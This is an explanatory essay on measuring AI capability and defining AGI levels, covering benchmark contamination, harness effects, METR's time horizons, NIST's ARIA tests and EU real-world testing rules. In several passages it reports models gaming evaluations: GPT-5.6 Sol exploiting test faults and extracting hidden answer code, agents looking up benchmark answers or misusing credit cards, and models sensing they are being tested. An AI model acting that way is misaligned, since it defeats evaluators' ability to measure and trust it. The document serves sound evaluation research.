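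OpenAI had become suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that seemed almost impossible. One of them required a parameter that the problem description didn't specify. In its reasoning, the model recalled that a later version of the software had introduced that parameter.

The audit also found flaws in the tests that decide whether a patch is correct. Engineers examined 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests accepted only one way of writing the solution, and others checked for functions that the problem description never mentioned. These flaws lower scores, unlike contamination, which raises them.

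Flawed problems and memorization together make high scores very hard to interpret. About 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, are flawed, so a good programmer with no inside knowledge would struggle to score above 84%. The best model had already reached 80.9%, so further gains might well come from remembering the benchmark instead of programming better.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. OpenAI later estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro were broken too.

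Leaked answers don't always change a score much. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6, working as a team of agents, on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, and found 11 problems that it had solved in unintended ways. When Anthropic removed the leaks and ran these problems again, eight of the 11 answers were still correct. The overall score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

Contamination is a particular problem for realistic tests. SWE-bench Verified is based on real programming problems, which testers could collect because they were public. AI developers had probably already collected them as training data for the same reason. Specialists can write new tasks in private, as they did for GDPval, but this is expensive, and outsiders can't check a test they can't see.

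### One model with two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small turn-based games that come without instructions. A player has to find out what the controls do, work out the goal and then reach it. People can solve all the games. The benchmark measures both whether the player succeeds and how many actions the player needs.

In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two best scores for the same model on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference came mainly from the harness. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and it let Astra carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its models. It also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can keep using earlier work.

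The two best scores also came from different settings for how much the model reasons before it acts. Comparing the harnesses at equal effort gives these results:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did far better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness and maximum effort. A report that gives only the model and the reasoning effort omits the harness, which affected the result most.

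Such omissions have already misled readers. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness. The improvement was still very large, but part of the reported gap came from the difference in harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had shown in July that retaining reasoning and condensing conversations could triple Sol's scores.

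ARC Prize plans to report both results because the standard harness allows a fair comparison between companies, while the adapter shows what a model can do with the software its developer made for it. A readiness assessor would ask which setup people will use. NASA reconsiders the TRL of inherited equipment when its design and surroundings change, but engineers usually can't change a hardware design by enabling two settings, as they can with an AI system.

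### How to score a model that cheats

A result can also depend on what the testers count as success. METR's 50% time horizon is an estimate of the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length here means the time a person would need, so a horizon of ten hours doesn't mean that the model worked for ten hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR bases the estimate on more than 100 programming tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

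When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with its usual harness. By cheating, METR means exploiting a fault in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden code that gave the expected answer. The time horizon depended enormously on how METR treated these attempts:

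| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which is why the interval is so wide. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged from other test scores and the general trend that Sol was not significantly ahead of the best models of the time.

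The readiness scale has no rule for cheating because hardware, unlike an AI system, does not tamper with the instruments that measure it. As with test conditions, the right rule may depend on whether the result supports a claim that the system is useful or a warning about what it can do. An employer should count cheating as failure, because a program that only appears to work is useless. In a warning, that rule could understate what the model can do, since a model that took a forbidden shortcut might also have been able to do the task properly.

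METR adds that the instructions in the harness and the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. Two testers could therefore get different horizons even if they use the same tasks and scoring rule.

### Inputs that change after the test

Suppose the railway company's complaints system does well in a three-month trial with real customers, and the company then replaces paper tickets with a phone app. Customers start complaining about failed payments and flat batteries. The trial took place in the system's operational environment, but that environment now includes complaints the system has never had to handle.

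*Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, a 2025 paper on military AI, warns that a model might reach TRL 7 and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. A system that identifies targets in clear weather may fail in fog, and one trained mostly on desert terrain may struggle in a jungle. A single field demonstration might not reveal these weaknesses. Mechanical systems, according to the paper, usually fail in predictable and repeatable ways.

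DoD's requirement to cover the full range of intended uses already includes fog and jungles, which are easy to list in advance, but changes that nobody thought of are harder to cover.

The paper's examples are illustrations, but Williams and colleagues measured how much changing inputs affected their forecasts for GPT-5.4, which were based on conversations with an earlier model, GPT-5.2. To isolate the effect, they ran GPT-5.4 in the same simulated environment on those conversations and on conversations from its own release. The change of conversations alone would have made the worst forecast wrong by a factor of only about 2.5. The actual worst error was a factor of 21, mostly because the simulation's software differed from the real product's.

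So users' requests changed less between successive versions of one chatbot than one might fear. When the researchers repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT data. The age of the data may not be the only reason for the larger error, since the people in WildChat had agreed to publish their conversations and may have avoided sensitive subjects.

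Williams and colleagues caution that their results don't show what would happen after a sudden increase in what a model can do. When a model improves, its inputs can change too, because people start asking for things they wouldn't have bothered to ask its predecessor for. This seldom happens with a valve, but it probably would with a system that people call an AGI. Its early users would soon give it work that the tests hadn't included.

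### When the test and the workplace use the same software

AI testing also has an advantage over hardware testing: for purely digital work, the test software can be identical to the workplace software. A laboratory can only approximate conditions on Mars, but a tester can install the same accounting program that a company uses and fill it with a copy of the company's records.

An environment is harder to copy exactly when the work depends on outside services that keep changing. Williams and colleagues instead had a language model imitate the responses of a programmer's tools, and tested this on coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff. Another model compared a real continuation of a session with a simulated one and had to pick the real one. At first it picked the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code from that date,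 examples of past responses and read-only access to network services. The figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, although a different judge might have noticed more.

Williams and colleagues didn't let the unreleased model act on live systems, because the test itself could then have caused the harm they were trying to forecast. In 2026 some AI tests affected outside systems, and one such incident led OpenAI to build a new evaluation. An open test environment therefore needs its own safeguards.

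A test can use a perfect copy of the software and still differ from real work in its people, stakes and duration. In a test with accounting software, for example, no client calls to say they have lost half the receipts. A tester can replay a year of invoices in an afternoon, but the suppliers in the records won't react when the system pays them twice.

A mistake in the copied accounts also costs nobody any money, so the people in the test may check the system's work less carefully than they would if their own firm had to pay. This may affect the model too. One question in Li and colleagues' benchmark is whether a subtly wrong answer would harm anyone in the real world. If a model can detect that nothing depends on its answer, it has a clue that it is in a test, even if every program around it is genuine.

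A short test can miss rare failures. A mistake that happens once in ten million conversations probably won't appear in a test of one million, but a popular chatbot could have ten million soon after its release.

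## What demonstration conditions for AGI levels could be

To publish an AGI level together with the kind of test behind it, evaluators need versions of the laboratory, relevant and operational environments that suit a general AI system. Most of the parts come from existing sources. METR lists what makes real tasks messier than benchmark tasks, a US government programme has tested AI applications in stages, and EU law distinguishes real-world testing from deployment. This reference proposes its own combination of these parts, which no standards body or AI company has adopted and nobody has tried.

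### Three kinds of demonstration

A general system should be able to organise a school trip for 60 pupils, for example. In a laboratory environment, testers give it the budget, the date, the coach prices and the pupils' allergies in one message, and it writes a plan. In a relevant environment, it gets a short request from a head teacher and a folder of last year's letters, and has to deal with people playing the parents and the coach company. In an operational environment, it organises a trip for a real school, where a teacher can step in before anything goes badly wrong.

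Seven conditions define each kind of demonstration:

| Condition | Laboratory | Relevant | Operational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | A random sample of real work, rewritten as self-contained exercises | The same tasks with their loose ends restored | Work that is actually waiting to be done, in workplaces chosen at random |
| Information supplied | Everything necessary, in the request | What a new colleague would get: a request, some files and people to ask | Whatever the workplace has |
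| People involved | Only graders | Volunteers or actors as clients and colleagues, some of them unhelpful or dishonest | Real clients and colleagues |
| Duration | One session | As long as the real task, with a speeded-up clock where nobody has to wait | The full length, plus time for mistakes to come to light |
| Consequences of error | None | Simulated losses that the system can't undo | Real but limited |
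| Permitted help | Only the tools that belong to the test article | Answers that a colleague would normally give | The same, plus a supervisor who may step in |
| Record kept | The exact test article and every attempt | Also the stressing conditions and full logs | Also interventions, incidents and excluded tasks |

The demonstrations in the laboratory and relevant environments use the same tasks, so a difference between their results comes from the conditions and not from harder tasks.

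A system can ask the teacher a sensible question without failing the task, since Morris and colleagues regard knowing when to ask for help as part of generality. If the supervisor has to rescue the trip, however, the task counts as failed, because otherwise a developer could raise the system's score by hiring better supervisors.

"At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults" also needs a rule about what those adults know. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), the paper in which METR introduced time horizons, reports that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers to solve some problems from an internal software project. A system might therefore beat the median skilled outsider and still be far behind the median insider. Under the candidate conditions, the people in the comparison have the relevant skill and get the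 same files, tools and briefing as the system in all three settings. If testers compared the system with outsiders in the laboratory and with experienced staff at work, part of any drop between the two settings would come from the stricter comparison.

To test how long an AI system can keep working, testers could borrow NASA's approach to a technology's lifetime. According to Beauchamp and Frerking, engineers identify the parts that limit its life at TRL 4, find out how those parts fail at TRL 5, and complete the life tests only at TRL 8. An AI agent that works for weeks may lose track of what it agreed in the first few days. Testers can look for this failure in a relevant setting before a school depends on the agent.

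### Stressing conditions from METR's list

A relevant environment has to reproduce the most stressing conditions of use. METR wrote its list of 16 "messiness" factors to describe how real work differs from its own benchmark tasks, so the list is a good place to find these conditions. Kwa and colleagues gave each benchmark task one point for each factor it contained. The average was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. After allowing for task length, each additional point lowered the success rate by about 8%.

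That figure comes from models released by early 2025, so it is weak evidence about current ones. Kwa and colleagues also chose factors they expected to make tasks harder for models, which probably made the effect look larger. The list is more useful for designing a setting than for predicting a score.

Testers can build 12 of the factors into a setting:

| METR's factor | How it could arise on the school trip |
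|---|---|
| Limited resource | The deposit can pay for only one booking |
| Not easily resettable | Parents have already received the first letter |
| Irreversible mistakes | The museum doesn't refund tickets |
| Dynamic environment | The coach company cancels during the planning |
| Difficult counterfactuals | Few parents reply, and the letter may or may not be the reason |
| Implicit requirements | Nobody mentions lunch, but 60 children will need it |
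| Unclear scoring | The head wants the trip to be cheap and educational, and doesn't say which matters more |
| Opponents who exploit weaknesses | A ticket reseller overcharges anyone who doesn't compare prices |
| No means of checking | Nobody can confirm that the plan works until the day |
| Real-time coordination | Two coaches and three guides have to arrive together |
| Information seeking | The allergy list is out of date |
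| Novel situation | The museum allows groups in only through a side entrance with stairs, and one pupil uses a wheelchair |

The other four factors don't describe the setting in this way. A real-life source is a requirement for the task, and scoring that isn't purely automatic concerns the grading. In the last two, the task requires the system to modify itself or to improve itself permanently. Few jobs involve either, so the candidate conditions leave them out.

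People who do the work should go through METR's list for each task and mark the factors that normally occur, and the testers should reproduce those. A minimum score, such as eight factors per task, would be simple to require, but testers would then add difficulties that the work doesn't contain. The testers should also include conditions that METR's list misses, such as the heavy system load in DoD's software levels or the continuous existence over a long period on Laird and Wray's list.

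A messier task isn't always harder for a model. In one of METR's experiments, people and OpenAI's o1 model had to find a fact in a collection of files. The testers then gave the files and folders meaningless names and removed the name of the report from the question. People needed 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. The original question referred to the "AR report", while the file's name contained "ARA report". The model often searched for the exact term, found nothing and guessed. Without the name, it searched more widely. Testers therefore have to measure the effect of each condition and can't assume that what makes a task harder for people also makes it harder for the system.

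Variation makes a setting more realistic but also harder to repeat. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends generating disturbances, such as network delays and late updates, from a recorded random seed. The seed is a starting number that makes a computer produce the same "random" sequence again, so two systems can face the same delay at the same moment. The paper also recommends that experts in the field write the workflows and the criteria for acceptable work. For the school trip, these experts would be teachers who have organised one.

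### NIST's three levels of testing

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, has piloted a staged AI testing programme called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) sets out three levels of testing. Model testing checks the abilities that a developer claims, red teaming stress-tests an application, and field testing examines how people use it. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes a pilot in which five organisations submitted seven applications. The tasks were to discuss a television series without giving away the plot, to plan meals and to plan travel.

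Model testing used fixed prompts, such as a request for hamburgers and hot dogs suitable for someone with coeliac disease. Red teamers tried to make the applications break their rules. NIST counted both giving out prohibited information and withholding permitted information as violations, so an application couldn't pass by refusing everything. The candidate conditions also count both, because a school can't use an assistant that declines to discuss allergies.

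Testers in ARIA's field testing chose their own questions, but their instructions began with "Suppose you want to plan a meal", and they then filled in a questionnaire on how likely they were to cook it. They did not need the answers for a real meal, so despite its name, the field testing is closer to a relevant demonstration than to an operational one.

NIST (2025) gives example scores from 0 to 10, where a higher score means a greater risk that the output was invalid or unreliable:

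| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

These are pilot results, and NIST cautions against comparing the applications. The level with the worst score differs from row to row, though. The meal planner did worst on the fixed prompts, perhaps because some contained traps that ordinary users wouldn't set, such as a request for burgers "the more raw, the better". In all three examples, the overall score is the worst of the three level scores, much as NASA gives a system the TRL of its least mature element.

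In the candidate scheme, model testing belongs to the demonstration in a laboratory environment. Red teaming and field testing belong to the demonstration in a relevant environment, because a system in use has to deal with both hostile and ordinary people. The testers should publish the result for each stage, since a good result in field testing doesn't make up for a bad one in model testing.

In the pilot, annotators couldn't always tell whether an application had broken a rule, and they answered "unable to determine" in 111 of 741 cases (15%). If testers dropped such cases, a system could improve its score by producing work that nobody can assess. Under the candidate conditions, testers count these cases as not meeting the standard and report how many there were.

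### The boundary between an operational test and deployment

Morris and colleagues didn't want an AGI level to depend on deployment, so an operational demonstration has to stop short of deploying the system. Article 3(57) of the EU AI Act defines "testing in real-world conditions" as temporary testing of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or other simulated environment, to gather reliable data and check whether the system meets the Act's requirements. Such testing doesn't count as putting the system on the market or into service, as long as the developer follows the rules in Article 57 or 60.

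Article 60 covers tests outside a regulatory sandbox, which is a programme where public authorities supervise the development and testing of new systems. The developer has to submit a plan for approval. The test may last up to six months and can be extended once, by up to another six. The people affected normally have to give informed consent and can withdraw. Qualified people have to oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

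The European Union amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change Article 3(57). The new definitions in Article 3 concern safety components and the sizes of companies. The amendments extend Article 60 to high-risk AI in more kinds of regulated product (Council of the EU, 2026). A new Article 60a lets member states permit real-world tests of AI in certain other products, including aircraft. These tests must meet many of the conditions in Article 60, but not the one about reversing the system's decisions, presumably because a manoeuvre in flight cannot be reversed.

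These rules apply to high-risk systems in the EU, such as some that screen job applicants. Most tests for an AGI level would fall outside them, but they still provide a workable boundary between demonstration and deployment. An operational demonstration has an end date, a plan written in advance, people who have agreed to take part and a supervisor who can overrule the system. If the system stays on after the end date or handles the work of people who haven't agreed, the developer has deployed it.

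A general system has no single "intended purpose", so the plan has to specify one for each trial. For the school trip, the purpose would be to organise a day out for one year group at one school. The developer can't add a payroll task halfway through the trial and count it as a second success.

### How to sample tasks and settings

An AGI level needs many such trials, and somebody has to choose them. The sampling could go as follows:

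1. An independent body publishes a register of cognitive work. It can start from official lists of occupations, but it should include unpaid, social and artistic tasks as well.
2. The body gives each kind of task a weight, such as the number of hours that people spend on it.
3. The developer fixes the test article, including the harness and the computing budget, and can't change it afterwards.
4. Testers draw tasks at random according to the weights.
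5. For each task, they also draw a setting at random from the places where people do that work. Planning a staff rota might lead to a hospital, a hotel or a bus depot.
6. They add a separate set of deliberately difficult cases to look for rare dangers, and report these results on their own. If they mixed them in, the percentage would no longer describe ordinary work.

The register will contain groups of very similar tasks, and a system that can do one task in a group will probably be able to do the rest. To account for this, Kwa and colleagues give each task in a group of *n* a weight of 1/√*n*. Nine kinds of invoice would then have a combined weight of three instead of nine. The square root is a compromise, since counting all nine fully would favour a system that is good at invoices, and counting them as a single task would ignore their differences.

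Drawing tasks from what people already ask AI systems to do would take less effort. *DuMateBench* (2026) builds its tasks from anonymised user sessions on a commercial platform for AI agents. Such sessions are better evidence of how people phrase requests than of what work exists, because people mostly bring an agent work they expect it to manage. A sample of their requests would leave out the tasks they have learned not to ask for, which are the ones a system is most likely to fail.

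### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer claims that its system is a Competent AGI, and the testers take "most" cognitive tasks to mean more than 50%.

The testers draw 200 tasks and run each one in the laboratory and in a relevant setting. Operational trials are slower and more expensive, so the testers run only 60. For each task, professionals who don't know who did the work decide whether it is at least as good as the median adult's.

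The sample is only part of the register, so the testers need a range for the success rate on all of it. If *p* is the share of successes and *n* the number of tasks, the Wilson interval, a standard method for percentages, runs between the two values of

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The system earns the level in a setting if the whole interval is above 50%, and fails to earn it if the whole interval is below. If the interval includes 50%, the result is undecided.

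| Setting | Tasks at the standard | Share | 95% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 170 of 200 | 85% | 79 to 89% | Competent |
| Relevant | 124 of 200 | 62% | 55 to 68% | Competent |
| Operational | 30 of 60 | 50% | 38 to 62% | Undecided |

The system's score dropped from 170 to 124 on the same tasks, so the testers can look up which tasks it newly failed and which stressing conditions those had in common. The further drop from 62% to 50% could be chance, because there were only 60 operational trials.

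A system rated "undecided" may still meet the threshold, because the trial results are consistent with a true success rate in operational settings of either 40% or 60%. The system would have needed 38 successes in 60 trials to earn the level. More trials would help only if the true rate is some distance from 50%. If the system succeeded in 55% of trials, the testers would need about 385 trials for the whole interval to be above the threshold.

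The calculation assumes that the tasks are independent. They might not be if the 200 relevant tasks came from 40 simulated workplaces, five from each, because one workplace with very poor records could cause failures on all five tasks. With a correlation of 0.2 between tasks in the same workplace, 200 tasks provide only as much information as 200 / (1 + 4 × 0.2), or about 111, independent tasks. The interval widens to about 53 to 70%, which is still above half.

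If the threshold were 90%, in line with Morris and colleagues' footnote, the system wouldn't be Competent even in the laboratory, where the interval ends at 89%. The threshold therefore has to be published before the tests begin.

The developer could report, "Competent in relevant settings (124 of 200 tasks); undecided in operational settings (30 of 60)," and then list the laboratory result, the register version, the exact test article and the dates. Stating the level and setting in the same phrase makes the setting harder to leave out of a headline. A developer with only the laboratory result would have to write, "Competent in the laboratory; not tested elsewhere."

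### A mathematician, a therapist and a dangerous skill

Where a mathematician works hardly matters. A proof is just as valid in a test as in a university department, and a tester can give the system the same papers and software that a mathematician uses. Demonstrations in the relevant and operational environments are therefore almost the same, and a colleague's actual unsolved problem can serve for both. A mistake would waste somebody's time but seldom hurt anyone.

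Duration makes this test difficult, because finding a proof can take months and an error may stay hidden for years. Testers who waited for every mistake to come to light would never publish a result. They could set a limit, such as three months of checking by independent experts, and correct the record if somebody finds an error later. A proof assistant, a program that checks each logical step, would shorten the wait where the system can write its proof in a suitable form, but it can't judge whether the theorem was worth proving. Choosing a good problem is part of a mathematician's job, so the sample also has to include tasks where the system must choose the problem itself, with mathematicians as judges.

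A therapist's work depends much more on the people involved. Laboratory tests can show whether the system responds appropriately to a one-paragraph description of a panic attack. For a relevant demonstration, trained actors or volunteers with mild problems could talk to it over several weeks. Language models shouldn't play the clients, because simulated patients did much better than real people in Bean and colleagues' medical trial.

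An operational demonstration would need real clients and a therapist who follows each session and can take over. Some of the EU's conditions are hard to meet, because a person in a crisis may not be able to give informed consent and nobody can reverse a cruel remark. The testers would probably begin with clients in a stable condition, so the result would apply only to them. For other clients, the report would read "not tested in an operational setting", and a clinic would have good reason to wait before using the system with them.

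Testers should test a system's ability to break into a hospital's computers only on a closed network, and the record should show that they left out the operational stage on purpose. They should report the result as a separate warning, not count it toward the AGI level. A system doesn't need this skill to be Competent at most cognitive tasks, and counting it would give developers a reason to improve it.

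For the warning, the testers allow expert help and don't wait for the whole interval to rise above 50%. Three successful break-ins out of 60 would justify precautions, even though that would be a very poor result for an assistant.

### Cost, biased samples and training for the test

Such a demonstration could be expensive, mainly because of the people it needs. Running an AI system many times can cost little. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025) reports 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks for about $40,000, or less than $2 a run. If five people did each of 200 tasks to provide a median for comparison, and reviewers examined their work and the system's, the total would be about 8,900 hours at GDPval's average times for doing and reviewing a task. At an assumed $100 an hour, that is roughly $890,000 for one setting, before paying any actors.

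A large AI company can afford that, but a university can't easily. Testers can keep the cost down by reusing the human results for later systems, as long as the tasks stay private. According to Beauchamp and Frerking, NASA tests at the lowest level of integration that will settle the question. For AI, this would mean testing part of a job by itself when its connections with the rest are routine.

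Updates are a bigger problem, because a developer may release a new version every month. Under the candidate rule, which resembles NASA's treatment of heritage equipment, a new version does not automatically keep any of its predecessor's results. The testers repeat the laboratory stage, which takes few resources, and a randomly chosen part of the relevant-environment stage. Until they have also repeated some operational trials, the report gives the old operational result, labelled with the old version's name.

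The second objection is that the sample will be biased however carefully the testers draw it. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) finds that many areas of work seem underrepresented in existing tests of AI agents, and that the instructions are often simple and follow a template, such as "pick up trash". A register would let anyone look up which kinds of work it contains, but it wouldn't remove the gaps.

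The source of the test tasks can matter more for assigning an AGI level than for ranking systems. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) compares tasks built from real-world records, such as accident reports, with tasks adapted from benchmarks. The 24 entries ranked almost identically on both kinds, with a correlation of 0.99, but the benchmark-based tasks were harder by 10.4 percentage points on average. A buyer who only wants the best system could use either kind. An AGI level has a fixed threshold, so a system that met the standard on 56% of tasks from records might meet it on only 46% of the benchmark-based tasks and fall below the threshold. The study tests behaviour in teams, such as resisting pressure to do something unsafe, and the gap may be different for other work. It does show that tasks from real records aren't always harder.

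Excluding tasks is another source of bias. In the worked example, the testers might have drawn 75 operational tasks and left out 15 because they were too dangerous to test. Depending on how the system would have done on those 15, its success rate on all 75 could be anywhere from 40% to 60%, even before allowing for chance. The testers can't remove this uncertainty, but they can publish the list of excluded tasks.

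The third objection is that developers will optimise their systems for the test. Training a system on the whole register can be legitimate, because the level is meant to identify systems that have learned to do most human work in settings they have never seen. It becomes a problem when the system instead learns the testers' habits, for example that the actor who plays a parent always mentions the allergy in the second message. New actors, private tasks and a fresh draw for each test make such habits less useful to learn.

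Testers can use the logs to check whether a success was genuine. Kapoor and Stroebl used a language model to inspect their logs and found agents that had searched for the benchmark on the website Hugging Face instead of solving the task. Other agents misused credit cards in flight-booking tasks. An automatic grader that checks only the final answer could miss both problems. Testers should therefore read the full logs for a random sample of successes and also look for signs of evaluation awareness.

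Finally, a developer whose system fails can try again. A system whose true success rate is exactly 50% has about a 2.5% chance of earning the level by luck in one series of tests. In ten independent series, the chance of earning it at least once rises to about 22%. Developers should have to register each series before it begins and publish all the results, including those for unreleased versions.
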